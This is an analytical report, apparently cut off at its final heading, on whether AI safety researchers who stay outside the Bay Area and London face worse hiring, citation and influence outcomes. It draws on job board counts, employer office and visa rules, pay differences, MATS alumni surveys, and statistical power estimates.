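# Career and Influence Outcomes of AI Safety Researchers Who Never Relocate to a Hub

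## Who counts as a researcher outside a hub, and which outcomes are compared

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend or because people misuse it. Technical researchers run experiments on existing models, study their inner workings and prove theorems about future ones; others work on laws, standards and the conduct of companies. Many of the field's employers, training programmes and shared offices are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and newcomers often hear that they should move to one of them. Many researchers never do, because of family, visas, money or preference. Anyone planning such a career, and funders deciding where to open the next office, have reason to care whether staying away makes it harder for researchers to get jobs, be cited or have their views considered.

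### The size of the field and the meaning of "hub"

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. (Two half-time researchers make one full-time equivalent.) McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400. McAleese searched for organisations using an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many staff at each worked on safety. The technical list had 604 people at 67 active organisations, and its best-fitting curve rises 21% a year. Extrapolating that rate takes the technical total past 700 during 2026.

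A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, objected that these figures cover only people at AI safety organisations, not everyone who works on AI safety. The list gave the Center 10 staff, but the reader counted about 18. It also left out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do safety work without using the label. McAleese agreed that the figure is a proxy. Some entries are too high. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant topics.

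Counts of papers also point to a larger field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 AI safety papers accepted by a set of machine-learning and AI-ethics conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. The six hundred people in the headcount, many of whom rarely write for conferences, are unlikely to account for all of those papers. A university lecturer in Warsaw who publishes on the robustness of language models would appear in the paper count but probably not in the headcount. The headcount is therefore least reliable for people who work away from the well-known organisations. It also doesn't record cities, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the field lives outside the Bay Area and London.

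The large employers are easier to locate. Five of the six biggest entries on McAleese's technical list have their headquarters in London or the Bay Area. The UK AI Security Institute (50 staff) and Google DeepMind (30) are in London, while Anthropic (40), the testing organisation METR (31) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29) are in the Bay Area. Together they make up 30% of the technical total. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, names the Bay Area and London as the main places for the work. It adds Oxford, New York, Pittsburgh and Boston as university cities with some openings, and says many research labs increasingly allow remote work.

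This pattern is partly historical. Many early AI safety researchers and funders came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. *Say Nay to the Bay as the Default* (2022) says the movement gathered in Oxford because its founding philosophers lived there, and in the Bay Area because some early American members did. The Bay Area became more attractive as members turned to AI, because the leading AI companies were nearby. Such a concentration is hard to undo. A reader of the essay recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, had considered moving from the Bay Area to Bellingham, Washington, a cheaper town, but dropped the plan because the existing community mattered too much.

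Writers define hubs differently. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, D.C., with honourable mentions for Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. Under a stricter definition, a researcher in Oxford would live outside a hub. In this report, "hub" means a city area with many AI safety employers, offices and events, specifically the San Francisco Bay Area (including Berkeley) and London, except where a source defines it otherwise.

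### Five careers that are easy to confuse

A *non-relocating researcher* does AI safety research from outside a hub and had not moved to one when the data was collected; short visits do not count as moving. A *remote researcher* works in a different place from their organisation or mentor, whether or not they once lived in a hub. An *independent researcher* has no employer, usually lives on grants or savings, and may live anywhere. The terms overlap, and surveys and staff lists often record only one of them. The careers below are invented.

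| Group | Career | Terms that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Never lived in a hub | Jana teaches statistics in Brno and publishes safety papers with co-authors she knows only from video calls. | Non-relocating |
| Visited a hub and went home | Mateus spends ten weeks in Berkeley at MATS, a programme that pairs trainees with research mentors, then returns to Recife and finishes the project with his mentor online. | Non-relocating and remote |
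| Moved after an offer | Ifeoma writes three safety papers in Lagos, receives an offer from a London lab and moves to take it up. | Non-relocating until the move |
| Left a hub | Greg works for five years at a San Francisco company, then moves to Adelaide and keeps his job. | Remote, but not non-relocating |
| Independent inside a hub | Colette lives in Berkeley on a one-year grant and eats lunch in an office full of lab staff. | Independent |

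Greg and Jana both work far from any hub. A reader who sees Greg listed as remote on a company's staff page may conclude that the company would hire Jana, but Greg's colleagues already knew his work when he left. If Colette finds a job quickly, a survey that sorts people by employment status would attribute that to independent research, though her lunches may have helped a good deal. A staff list compiled a year after Ifeoma's move lists her as a London researcher, although she won the offer in Lagos.

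Mateus is the hardest to classify. He counts as non-relocating because he never moved, but he may have gained much of what Jana lacks during his ten weeks among mentors and other trainees. Where the data allow it, the two belong in separate rows.

### Hired, cited and heard

For hiring, a usable measure is whether someone gets a paid research post within a fixed period, say two years. The period has to start at an event that everyone in the comparison shares, such as the end of a training programme or a first application. Otherwise people who started earlier will look better only because they have had longer to succeed. People are grouped by where they live at the start of the period, so Ifeoma's offer counts as a success for someone outside a hub. The measure also needs a rule on whether a one-year grant counts as a post, since that determines whether Colette has already succeeded or is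 still looking.

Raw citation totals favour old papers and crowded topics. Dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same year on the same topic corrects for this. Suppose Jana's 2023 paper has 30 citations where comparable papers average 20, and a London lab's 2021 paper has 60 where comparable papers average 80. Jana's paper then scores 1.5 and the lab's 0.75, which reverses their order. The correction matters more than usual in a field that grows this fast. *Whose Safety?* counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, so papers published only a year or two apart had very different numbers of potential citers early on. A few papers collect a large share of all citations and pull the average up, so when the comparison group is small, a paper's rank among its peers is a safer measure than the ratio.

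Being heard means that people who set agendas invite a researcher, read the work or answer it. They include research leads who choose a lab's projects, grantmakers, and officials who draft rules. Views and downloads are a poor measure because they don't identify the readers. Better measures are invitations to speak or to join a closed workshop, written replies from people who can act on the work, and references to it in a company's or government's own documents. Each needs a count of attempts beside it, since three replies to four emails suggest much higher standing than three replies to ninety.

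For all three outcomes, a list of successes, such as a dozen people who found safety jobs while living in small towns, proves that success is possible. It isn't enough to calculate a success rate, because that means dividing the successes by everyone who tried, and nobody has listed the people who tried and failed.

Even rates can mislead when the groups differ. Suppose employers hire 40% of experienced applicants and 10% of beginners, regardless of location. If 100 applicants in a hub include 80 experienced people and 20 beginners, 34 are hired (32 plus 2). If 100 applicants elsewhere include 20 experienced people and 80 beginners, 16 are hired (8 plus 8). The hub's rate is more than twice as high, although location played no part in any decision. Measuring the effect of location requires comparing people with similar experience, skills and interests who live in different places.

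### The case for moving and the case for staying

*What's the theory of change of "Come to the bay over the summer!"?* (2022), an essay by a community organiser who had come to Berkeley, describes the benefits of being there. The first is access to the best-known researchers, who are usually fully booked at conferences but whom a visitor can run into in a shared office in Berkeley. Being let into that office also earns the visitor some trust. People nearby can judge a newcomer's potential better than they could on a call. Visitors also learn which groups are working on what, where they disagree, what employers look for and which fellowships are open. The author had planned a career in alignment research (the part of the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) without realising how much the main groups' premises differed. The author guessed that talking from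 a distance to people who know the Bay Area would give less than half of the benefit.

A year later the same author added a correction, saying that the original had been overconfident and that the gains had depended on particular daily activities, access to particular offices and an outgoing personality. Other visitors had got substantially less out of the trip, and many disliked the place. The essay is also limited as evidence about relocation because it recommends only a summer stay. Someone who takes the advice and flies home in September has not relocated and is in the same position as Mateus.

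Some readers who replied to *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* (2026), where "EAs" are effective altruists, argued for living in a hub all year. One reasoned that frugality can save a person at most their whole budget, while a move might multiply their earnings or impact by ten, and recommended Berkeley or London for safety work. This conclusion depends on the tenfold figure, which is an assumption. Another reader had gone home to Melbourne after four years in London and suspected that their impact had dropped a lot, despite going to a conference or two each year. This is better evidence than most because it compares the same person in two places. But the move also changed their country and time zone, and the reader thought that living outside a hub in the same country as most employers would hurt less.

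A resident of Sheffield wrote in an essay that London housing costs roughly three to six times as much as housing there. The savings can pay for a longer job search, more study or a riskier project. In the writer's experience, people overestimate what a hub gives them, especially after the first one to three months, and many friends in hubs work from home and attend at most two events a month. A critic replied that even 10 or 20 events a year is a lot. The writer also made exceptions for people early in their careers, people whose team already shares a location, and some people in AI safety who benefit from hearing local news sooner. These exceptions cover many of the people deciding whether to move for a first safety job.

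*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues for opening offices where people already live. It says that mid-career professionals often cannot move as students can, even when they are convinced the work matters, and that the field loses them when jobs require or strongly favour relocation. A shared office in Seattle or Montreal could house remote staff, local academics and new organisations. It might also reduce groupthink. The author sees different priorities in Britain and the Bay Area and thinks the debate between them improves both. The essay also lists objections. Good founders have other valuable things to do, an office needs a community that may not form without an office, and the cost is high. Concentrating researchers in a few places may also be so productive that a new hub does net harm by keeping people away from the existing ones.

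There is a little evidence on the second objection. In *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* (2026), the founder of the Lisbon AI Safety Hub reported finding considerable interest in Portugal once the hub existed, from people who previously had nowhere to go. This shows demand for a meeting place, but not how many of those people went on to research posts.

Even critics of the Bay Area tend to make an exception for AI safety. *Say Nay to the Bay as the Default* wanted American effective altruism to centre on the East Coast but accepted that safety groups already in the Bay Area might be best placed there. One reader called the case for keeping the main hub near the leading AI companies "totally ironclad" for anyone who ranks AI as the greatest risk. Another replied that DeepMind was mostly in London and that only one of the top 20 universities for AI research was in the Bay Area, while seven were in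 China. This reader conceded that the small amount of academic safety research was mostly at Berkeley and Oxford.

Much of this disagreement depends on how a hub helps. If daily conversation makes research better, a move benefits both the researcher and the field. But proximity may mainly make people visible to those who hand out jobs and invitations, in which case the mover gains and an equally able candidate who stayed home loses out. A reader of the Berkeley essay raised this worry, calling it gatekeeping, and pointed to people with families to support and people who don't socialise easily. If visibility is the main benefit, Jana might still be right to move, but a funder who paid for a hundred such moves would mostly have changed who gets the jobs and invitations.

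## How location enters hiring

A hire usually starts with an advertised post. The employer decides who may apply, screens the applicants, tests a few of them, arranges a visa if the chosen candidate needs one, and makes an offer. Distance from a hub can count against a candidate at any of these steps, but it affects some candidates more than others. A researcher in Leeds may struggle with a rule about days in a London office but already has the right to work in Britain. Jana, the statistician in Brno, would struggle with the same rule and also need a visa.

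### How many posts are open outside the hubs

In 2023, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 112 roles in AI safety and policy: 61 in San Francisco, 16 in London and 35 elsewhere or remote. If the 77 roles in San Francisco and London all required people to live nearby, at most 35 roles, or 31%, were open to someone who would not move to either city.

The number was smaller for any one person. Jana can't use a job tied to an office in Washington, D.C. or San Francisco, and many remote jobs are restricted to certain countries. When 80,000 Hours listed 897 roles across all its causes in 2024, 106 were labeled "Remote, Global", 47 "Remote, USA" and 19 "Remote, UK". Jana could have applied for the 106 global roles, or 12%, plus any in Brno. An American in Ohio could also have applied for the 47 US roles, for a total of at most 17%, since a job can have two labels. These shares are only a rough guide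 to AI safety because they include jobs in global health and climate policy.

By November 2026, 80,000 Hours' directory of highlighted employers included 45 that work on AI safety and policy, of which 16 (36%) were tagged "Remote, Global". This figure isn't directly comparable with the 31% from 2023, which is a share of jobs rather than employers. The 2026 figure counts a think tank with two vacancies the same as Anthropic, which had 39. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 95 relevant vacancies between them, and none of the three had the remote tag. Of the 16 employers with the tag, nine showed how many vacancies they had, for a total of 52.

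The tag also doesn't guarantee that a particular post is remote. METR has the tag, but in March 2026 it advertised a senior machine-learning research post for the Bay Area only. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI, has the tag too. In 2023 it preferred its summer fellows to work in London but considered people who couldn't relocate, and it had taken one fully remote fellow in 2022.

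AI Safety Careers, another job board, gives a rougher count of individual posts. In May 2026 it had 504 active roles, and its separate list of *remote ai safety jobs* had 97, about 19%. The remote list includes hourly compliance work, so the share for research could be quite different. None of these figures points to a large increase in remote hiring since 2023, but they measure such different things that they could easily fail to show a moderate one.

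According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, its job board carried an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. If the share outside the hubs stayed at 31%, the number there rose from about 20 a month to 33. Some of the growth may be due to better searching, which the charity says has improved. It also knows nonprofits best and may miss jobs elsewhere. For example, it would probably miss a job that a Czech university advertised only in Czech.

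A longer record covers the 3,654 AI safety and security roles that 540 organisations advertised on the board between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. The published analysis counted the skill labels that the charity attaches to each post, sorted many of the employers by type, and looked separately at leadership jobs. Research was the most common label, on 43% of posts, followed by policy (24%), software engineering (21%) and information security (19%); a post can have several labels. If the same share held for the 35 non-hub posts of 2023, about 15 of them would be research posts. The analysis did not break the posts down by location, although the board gives a place for each one, and doing so would answer much of what the smaller counts leave open.

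Any such breakdown would depend heavily on two employers. Anthropic placed 253 of the posts and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) 215, together 13% of the total. Anthropic accounts for 39% of the posts at AI companies, and AISI for 56% of those at public institutions. Both recruit mainly for offices in hubs. If either stopped hiring for six months, the share of remote posts on the board would rise even if no employer had become more willing to hire remotely.

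Universities may matter more to people who don't relocate than discussion of AI labs suggests. They advertised 229 of the posts, and 196 of these called for research skills, compared with 239 at AI companies. Many universities are outside the hubs. In early March 2026, Bonn, Stuttgart and Potsdam had openings in AI safety or explainable AI. Such a job suits someone who already lives nearby, but Jana would have to move to Germany, though not to a hub.

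### Office rules and "remote-friendly" jobs

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* listed research posts in alignment science only in San Francisco and London, and posts in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, only in San Francisco. Several other research posts, including some on pre-training and reward models, had the label "Remote-Friendly (Travel-Required)", as did a post for an engineer to attack the company's own safeguards. Anthropic evidently thinks some research can be done remotely, which suggests the rule for alignment reflects how those teams like to work.

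"Remote-friendly" jobs still involve a lot of travel. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, most staff are in the Bay Area and come to the office regularly, while some live further away and come in for one week a month. That schedule is tolerable from Denver, but someone in Recife would have to make twelve intercontinental trips a year. An Anthropic employee had earlier given applicants a similar rule, a quarter of each month in San Francisco. The employee admitted that it lost the company some talent but thought the cultural benefits were worth it, and attributed most of the friction of remote work to time zones. If that is right, Vancouver is a much better base than Lisbon, even though a rule about weeks in the office would be the same for both.

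Some remote jobs exclude people in most countries. The Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month paid research placement, has shared workspaces in London and Berkeley and also takes remote fellows, but they must be in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada throughout and have permission to work there. A Canadian in Halifax qualifies, but Jana and Mateus would need a second passport or a suitable visa. Other employers set different limits. In early 2026 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, advertised a data scientist job open to people in Los Angeles or anywhere else in the United States, while the forecasting group Epoch AI was looking for researchers anywhere in the world.

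According to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, staff can work from a central London office or similar government offices in Birmingham, Bristol, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh and Salford, with hybrid working and occasional remote work from abroad. Particular posts can be stricter. Successful candidates for AISI's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* job would live in the UK and work from the London office at least three days a week, according to an AI-written summary of the advert.

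The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, advertised seven posts in early March 2026, all in the Bay Area. Kairos, by contrast, describes itself as remote-first with a "center of gravity" in the Bay Area, and its whole team meets three times a year. It is a nonprofit founded in 2024 that runs training programmes for people entering the field. Its vacancies are mostly for organisers and managers, so its policy is better evidence that a small organisation can work remotely than that research jobs can be done that way.

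The table lists salaries alongside these rules. AISI's salaries come from *Misuse Red Team*, its September 2026 advert for researchers and engineers. The Center's come from a copy of its adverts on the job site Jobera.

| Employer | Place of work | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco or London for alignment science; some other posts remote-friendly with regular travel | For fellows, $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week |
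| AISI | London, or another government office where the post allows it | Most offers £65,000–£145,000, depending on the scope of the role and experience |
| Center for AI Safety | San Francisco | $150,000–$250,000 for one senior post on special projects |
| Kairos | Remote, with three team retreats a year | Senior posts $140,000–$195,000, and up to $270,000 in the Bay Area |

Employers outside AI safety vary just as much in how much remote work they allow. In the United States, the share of job adverts that allow at least one remote day a week more than tripled between 2019 and 2026, but companies in the same industry still differ widely, even when recruiting for the same occupations. The figure includes jobs with only one day a week at home, which helps someone in Leeds with a London job but not someone in Lagos.

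### Screening, referrals and trials

Remote jobs can make up a different share of adverts than of hires, because an employer may advertise one vacancy twice or hire several people from one advert. Suppose a London institute hires five researchers from one advert and a remote group hires one from another. Half of the adverts were remote, but only one of the six hires was.

Employers fill many other jobs without listing them on a job board, in closed rounds where they approach people they already know about. 80,000 Hours says it often hears from employers who would love to hire people with decades of experience, but that these jobs may not be publicly advertised. The charity also has its own headhunting team. In a 2026 job advert, copied on the careers site Escape the City, it sought someone to expand the database of candidates the team can share, especially in the groups that hiring managers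 find hardest to reach.

Much of hiring depends on who knows whom. In June 2026 Kairos' Head of Talent Operations advertised for someone to organise referrals so that "good matches don't depend on whether someone thinks to ask Neav", a colleague at the organisation. Colette, who eats lunch in a Berkeley office, has more chances to meet people like Neav than Jana has. But informal referrals favour whoever the recruiter has met, and a recruiter who works with online programmes may know plenty of people in Brno or Recife. There seem to be no public figures on how many AI safety hires begin with a referral, or on where the referred people were living.

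Kairos is trying to make such people easier to find with Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants. Programmes such as MATS, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Horizon, which places people in US policy jobs, would add people who consent, and employers would search it for candidates. An advert for an engineer to build the database, on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board*, lists 80,000 Hours as another organisation it would connect. The job is a part-time contract open to applicants anywhere. Candidates can see everything on their own profile, add to it, or opt out at any time. Kairos also hopes the database will lead to a common application form for research programmes and a way to track what becomes of their participants.

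The director of Frame, which recruits people to communicate about AI safety, complained that getting names from another organisation's applicant pool took far too many steps, even when the applicants had agreed to share their details. Those applicants then had to fill in Frame's own form, which repeated some of the same basic questions.

Talent Commons was still in a pilot with US organisations when Kairos described it in 2026, so it's too early to judge. Its coverage will depend on which programmes join. Mateus would probably be in it, because he went through MATS. Jana has published good papers but never attended a partner's programme or applied to one, so a recruiter searching the database wouldn't find her. A recruiter who finds a candidate in Recife can still decide to interview only people in San Francisco. A useful early test would be whether employers contact more people outside the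 hubs after they start using Talent Commons.

The tests that follow are often easier to take from a distance. For a technical post, AISI asks for a CV and a short statement, sets one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and holds two to four interviews. A take-home test is the same wherever the candidate lives. References may put distant candidates at a disadvantage. The Fellows Program at Anthropic checks them alongside the initial application, and a letter from a mentor the company knows may carry more weight than one from an equally able professor it doesn't know. Some employers also use work trials, in which a candidate works with the team on real tasks for days or weeks. A trial in the office requires travel, time off from a current job and, for a foreigner, possibly permission to work. A remote trial avoids the travel and gives a distant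 candidate a rare chance to show colleagues how they work.

### Visas and security checks

Visa requirements depend on citizenship rather than distance from a hub. An American in Ohio can accept a job in San Francisco without a visa, while a Brazilian who already lives in San Francisco may need a sponsor to stay. Comparisons that group everyone outside a hub together will mix the effects of visa problems with those of distance.

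The largest employers tend to sponsor visas. Anthropic sponsors visas and US green cards for eligible roles. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. Sponsorship is less common across the field. In its November 2026 directory, 80,000 Hours tagged 12 of the 45 AI employers "Visa sponsorship". Only four of those 12 also had the global remote tag, and 21 of the 45 had neither tag. But the tags miss some sponsors, because AISI is among the 21.

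Job-level figures from 2024 are similar. 80,000 Hours had confirmed that the employer could sponsor a visa for 89 of 442 US roles (20%) and 37 of 157 UK roles (24%), again across all causes. Some of the other roles may also have been open to sponsorship, but a foreign applicant would have had to ask about roughly four out of five jobs.

Vetting can still be an obstacle for sponsored candidates. AISI strongly prefers candidates eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, a higher level, usually requires ten. Not every post needs more than the basic checks, but Ifeoma, applying from Lagos, could meet the nationality rule for a technical job and still be less attractive than an equally good researcher in Cardiff, who also lives outside a hub but has spent more time in the UK.

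Visa rules can prevent people from following the usual advice to move first and look for work afterwards. An independent alignment researcher from Canada, who was considering both hubs, found that the US options open to Canadians required a job. The researcher could live in London for two years without one, but would then need an employer to stay longer. The researcher asked whether a university might sponsor someone living on grants, and was content to stay in Canada and work remotely if not. Visas also worry some MATS fellows. People who need a job offer before they can move have to compete for it from abroad.

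### The offer

Location affects pay even where the work is the same. Kairos sets the top of its Bay Area range 38% above the top of its base range, for both senior posts and generalists, and also pays more in London, Washington, Boston and New York. For one 2026 job, in a listing copied on Escape the City, 80,000 Hours offered $126,000–$163,000 in San Francisco, $97,000–$125,000 to remote staff in the United States and $88,000–$114,000 to remote staff in other countries. The San Francisco pay is 30% above the remote US rate and 43% above the remote rate elsewhere. Some research employers don't vary pay in this way. FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, advertised a research lead's post on AI Safety Careers at $170,000–$250,000, whether in the Bay Area or remote.

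A lower salary outside a hub can be worth as much as a higher one in a hub, or more, because housing is often far cheaper. In Recife, $88,000 may go further than $126,000 in San Francisco. Lower pay may even help remote candidates get hired, since an employer with a fixed budget can afford more of them. But it makes moving to a hub later harder, because they will have saved for a far more expensive city on a smaller salary.

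Some people turn down a good offer, or never seek one, because they can't risk the move. *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?*, an essay on talent that the field may be missing, lists the likely reasons: children or elderly parents, a mortgage, little savings, no friends or family who could help if things went wrong, and a background that would make it hard to find another job. According to the essay, these are probably more common among people born into poorer families. This account is a hypothesis without survey data. But someone who has ruled out moving for these reasons won't apply for a London post, so a shortage of hires from outside the hubs may partly reflect who applied.

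## What MATS alumni surveys show, including fellows who worked remotely

Job adverts don't show what happens to people who look for work from Recife or Brno. The best-documented group in AI safety is the alumni of MATS, the mentoring programme that Mateus attended. MATS has published a good deal about their jobs and papers, but no results by location. The closest thing to a comparison comes from one small 2024 cohort in which almost half of the fellows worked remotely.

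### How MATS works

MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, runs for 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the programme starting in January 2027 will take place in Berkeley and London, and most fellows have chosen Berkeley in the past. Fellows work 40 hours a week, including at least one hour with their mentor. MATS pays $1,600 a week and covers travel and housing, so people without savings can afford three months in an expensive city. It provides visas for Berkeley but can't help with visas for London.

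About three-quarters of fellows go on to an optional extension, which now lasts 6 to 12 months. They can spend it in Berkeley, London or Washington, D.C., or work remotely if their mentor agrees. Remote work during the main programme is harder to arrange. MATS decides case by case, based mainly on the mentor's preference, and in its autumn 2026 call for applications it offered the option only to "exceptional candidates". If those remote fellows later did well, their success would partly reflect how MATS had chosen them.

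### The 2024 alumni survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD.

About 78% were doing alignment work, with 49% "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% doing alignment research independently. (Control research looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they have harmful goals.) The success rate is therefore 78% if a grant like Colette's counts as a job and 49% if it doesn't. The 49% includes interns, so it isn't a rate of permanent employment.

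Since leaving MATS, 54% of respondents, or about 39 people, had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. If all 39 gave details, that makes 25 people, about a third of the respondents. The 64% excludes everyone whom employers turned down at the application stage or after the first round of interviews, so it doesn't measure an alumnus's chance of getting a job.

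During or after the programme, 68% of respondents had published alignment research. The most common form was a post on LessWrong, an online forum that many safety researchers read; 45% had written one. MATS also asked whether the work would have existed without the programme, and 78% answered that it "possibly" or "probably" would not. MATS had brought publication forward by one to six months, 14% thought, and 10% thought by more than six. These are alumni's guesses about what would have happened without MATS, and people who enjoyed the programme may overstate its effect.

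MATS did not report where respondents lived, so readers cannot tell how many of the 78% stayed in Berkeley and how many returned home to places like Brazil.

### What the missing replies could change

With 72 responses and a response rate of 46%, the survey went to about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not answer. About 56 of the respondents were doing alignment work. The share among all 157 would be 36% (56 of 157) if none of the non-respondents were doing alignment work, 63% if half were, and 90% (141 of 157) if all were. Both extremes are unlikely, but any share between them is consistent with the survey. The same calculation for the 49% of respondents who were employed or interning gives a range from 22% to 76%.

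Alumni who answered the survey late may have differed from the rest, though the evidence is weak. Only one of the 72 respondents in the published statistics was working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. MATS later named two more alumni from these programmes who had chosen that answer, and both had first filled in the survey in September 2024, too late to be included. Several other alumni also answered late, but MATS did not publish their jobs.

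Missing replies could make alumni outside hubs look more likely to do safety work than they are. Suppose 60 of 100 alumni in hubs and 60 of 100 elsewhere do safety work, and all 120 answer the survey. Of the remaining 40 in each group, half of those in hubs answer because they still see MATS staff at events, and none of those elsewhere do. The share of respondents doing safety work would then be 75% in hubs and 100% elsewhere, although the true share is 60% in both groups. A high figure for alumni who went home would therefore mean little without a response rate for that group.

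### Remote and office-based fellows in the spring 2024 extension

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. The extension that followed ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. MATS received 50 applications for it and accepted 36, based on mentors' endorsements, research plans and whether the fellows had found their own funding. Of the 36, 16 (about 45%) worked from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office, 4 (11%) worked from FAR Labs in Berkeley, and 16 (about 45%) worked remotely.

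The remote fellows mostly gave visa or personal reasons for working remotely. Visa rules also help explain why so few chose Berkeley. MATS noted that fellows could get permission to do independent research in London for up to six months, while the United States typically limits visitors to three. Some remote fellows already lived in the United States and preferred to stay where they were.

These fellows resemble Mateus much more than Jana. They had already completed the main programme, met a mentor and a cohort, and persuaded the mentor to endorse four more months of work. Their careers could be evidence about people who visit a hub and then leave, but not about people who never go.

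The remote and office-based groups were also not clearly separate. Some remote fellows had access to shared offices such as FAR Labs and Constellation, both in Berkeley, so "remote" did not always mean outside a hub. Of those who signed up for the London office, 58% used it regularly, 25% came less often and 17% came rarely or never.

Fellows who came in got things that are hard to provide by video. MATS arranged a visit to Google DeepMind's London offices, where fellows could pitch their projects to safety researchers. Fellows gave short talks on Tuesdays, and visitors and groups such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave talks on Thursdays. All fellows, including remote ones, could have a research manager, a staff member who helps plan and finish a project. Fellows asked MATS to do more to connect remote colleagues with one another and with people in the field. They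 advised future remote fellows to choose a location and working conditions carefully and to consider at least visiting London or Berkeley.

About five months after the extension, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the fellows. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work and three (17%) were unemployed. The table gives their positions in more detail.

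| Position in December 2024 | Share of the 18 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| Established organisation | 6% or about 17% | 1 or 3 |
| Unemployed | 17% | 3 |
| Industry job outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| Co-founder of a safety organisation | 6% | 1 |

The two figures for established organisations come from different parts of the same retrospective and imply very different hiring rates. MATS put 6% (one in 18) at "technical safety orgs" in the summary and about 17% (three in 18) at "established orgs" in the body. The higher figure fits the other categories better, because the table adds up to 18 people with three in that row and only 16 with one. But the missing two might have worked at organisations that MATS did not class as technical.

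The publication figures also differ between the summary and the body. In the summary, 75% of fellows published in some form and 57% of those had a paper accepted at a conference, which works out to 43% of all fellows. In the body, 57% of all fellows had published a peer-reviewed paper.

Only 18 of the cohort's 36 members took part in the follow-up. The share of the whole cohort working full-time on safety could therefore be anywhere from 31%, if none of the other 18 were, to 81%, if all of them were.

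Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced models. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and did. One fellow joined a frontier lab in a technical job unrelated to safety. Another got the job they had wanted at a safety organisation and thought it "probably only happened because of MATS". More than half of the cohort had worked from an office in a hub, so remote work can't fully explain the disappointments. MATS pointed to the small number of jobs, and many fellows worried that they lacked the three to five years of engineering experience that top labs wanted.

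MATS did not say how many of the 18 had been remote, or how their results compared with those of the office group. A good reason may be that only three people were unemployed, so even a simple table by location could make it easy for colleagues to identify them.

An earlier survey, taken at the end of the extension, can't fill the gap because most of its 16 respondents were from the London office. Between 30% and 50% raised visa problems or geographic limits, including too few jobs outside the Bay Area and too few local research communities in countries such as India. The remote fellows, many of whom had stayed away from the offices because of visas, would probably have raised these problems more often.

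Here too, a comparison by location would mix the effects of visas with those of distance. If fewer remote fellows found jobs, the cause might be visa restrictions rather than remote work. Other remote fellows might never have applied for a job. For example, a fellow in an American university town might already have been planning a PhD there.

### How large a difference 36 fellows could reveal

If MATS had traced all 36 fellows and published the results by location, the two groups would differ somewhat by chance alone, so an analyst would need a rule for deciding when a gap is too large to attribute to chance. Testing at the *5% level* means accepting a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. *Power* is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

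For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people and an overall success rate of p, the smallest gap that meets both standards is approximately

2.8 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The square root is the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. The multiplier is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. With 16 remote fellows, 20 in offices and a job rate of 60%, the square root is 0.164 and the result is 0.46, or 46 percentage points. For example, if the true rates were 80% for office-based fellows and 34% for remote ones, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

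Few people would expect a gap that large between fellows who had all completed the same programme. A gap of 20 points would still matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to go home, and a study of this size would miss it about three times out of four. A report of "no significant difference" from MATS would therefore have given remote fellows little reassurance.

The next table shows how the smallest detectable gap shrinks as the groups grow, with the job rate still at 60%.

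| Remote fellows | Office-based fellows | Smallest gap reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 65 points |
| 16 | 20 | 46 points |
| 40 | 50 | 29 points |
| 160 | 200 | 15 points |

The top row is roughly what the 18 people in the follow-up would allow if remote and office-based fellows answered at the same rate. The third row is about what one recent cohort of 120 fellows could provide, with three-quarters continuing into the extension and 45% of those working remotely. The bottom row would take four such cohorts. MATS planned three programmes for 2026, so it could collect that much data in less than two years. However, the remote share may have fallen since 2024 because MATS now strongly encourages extension fellows to work from one of its hubs, in which case it would need more cohorts.

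### Later figures, still without locations

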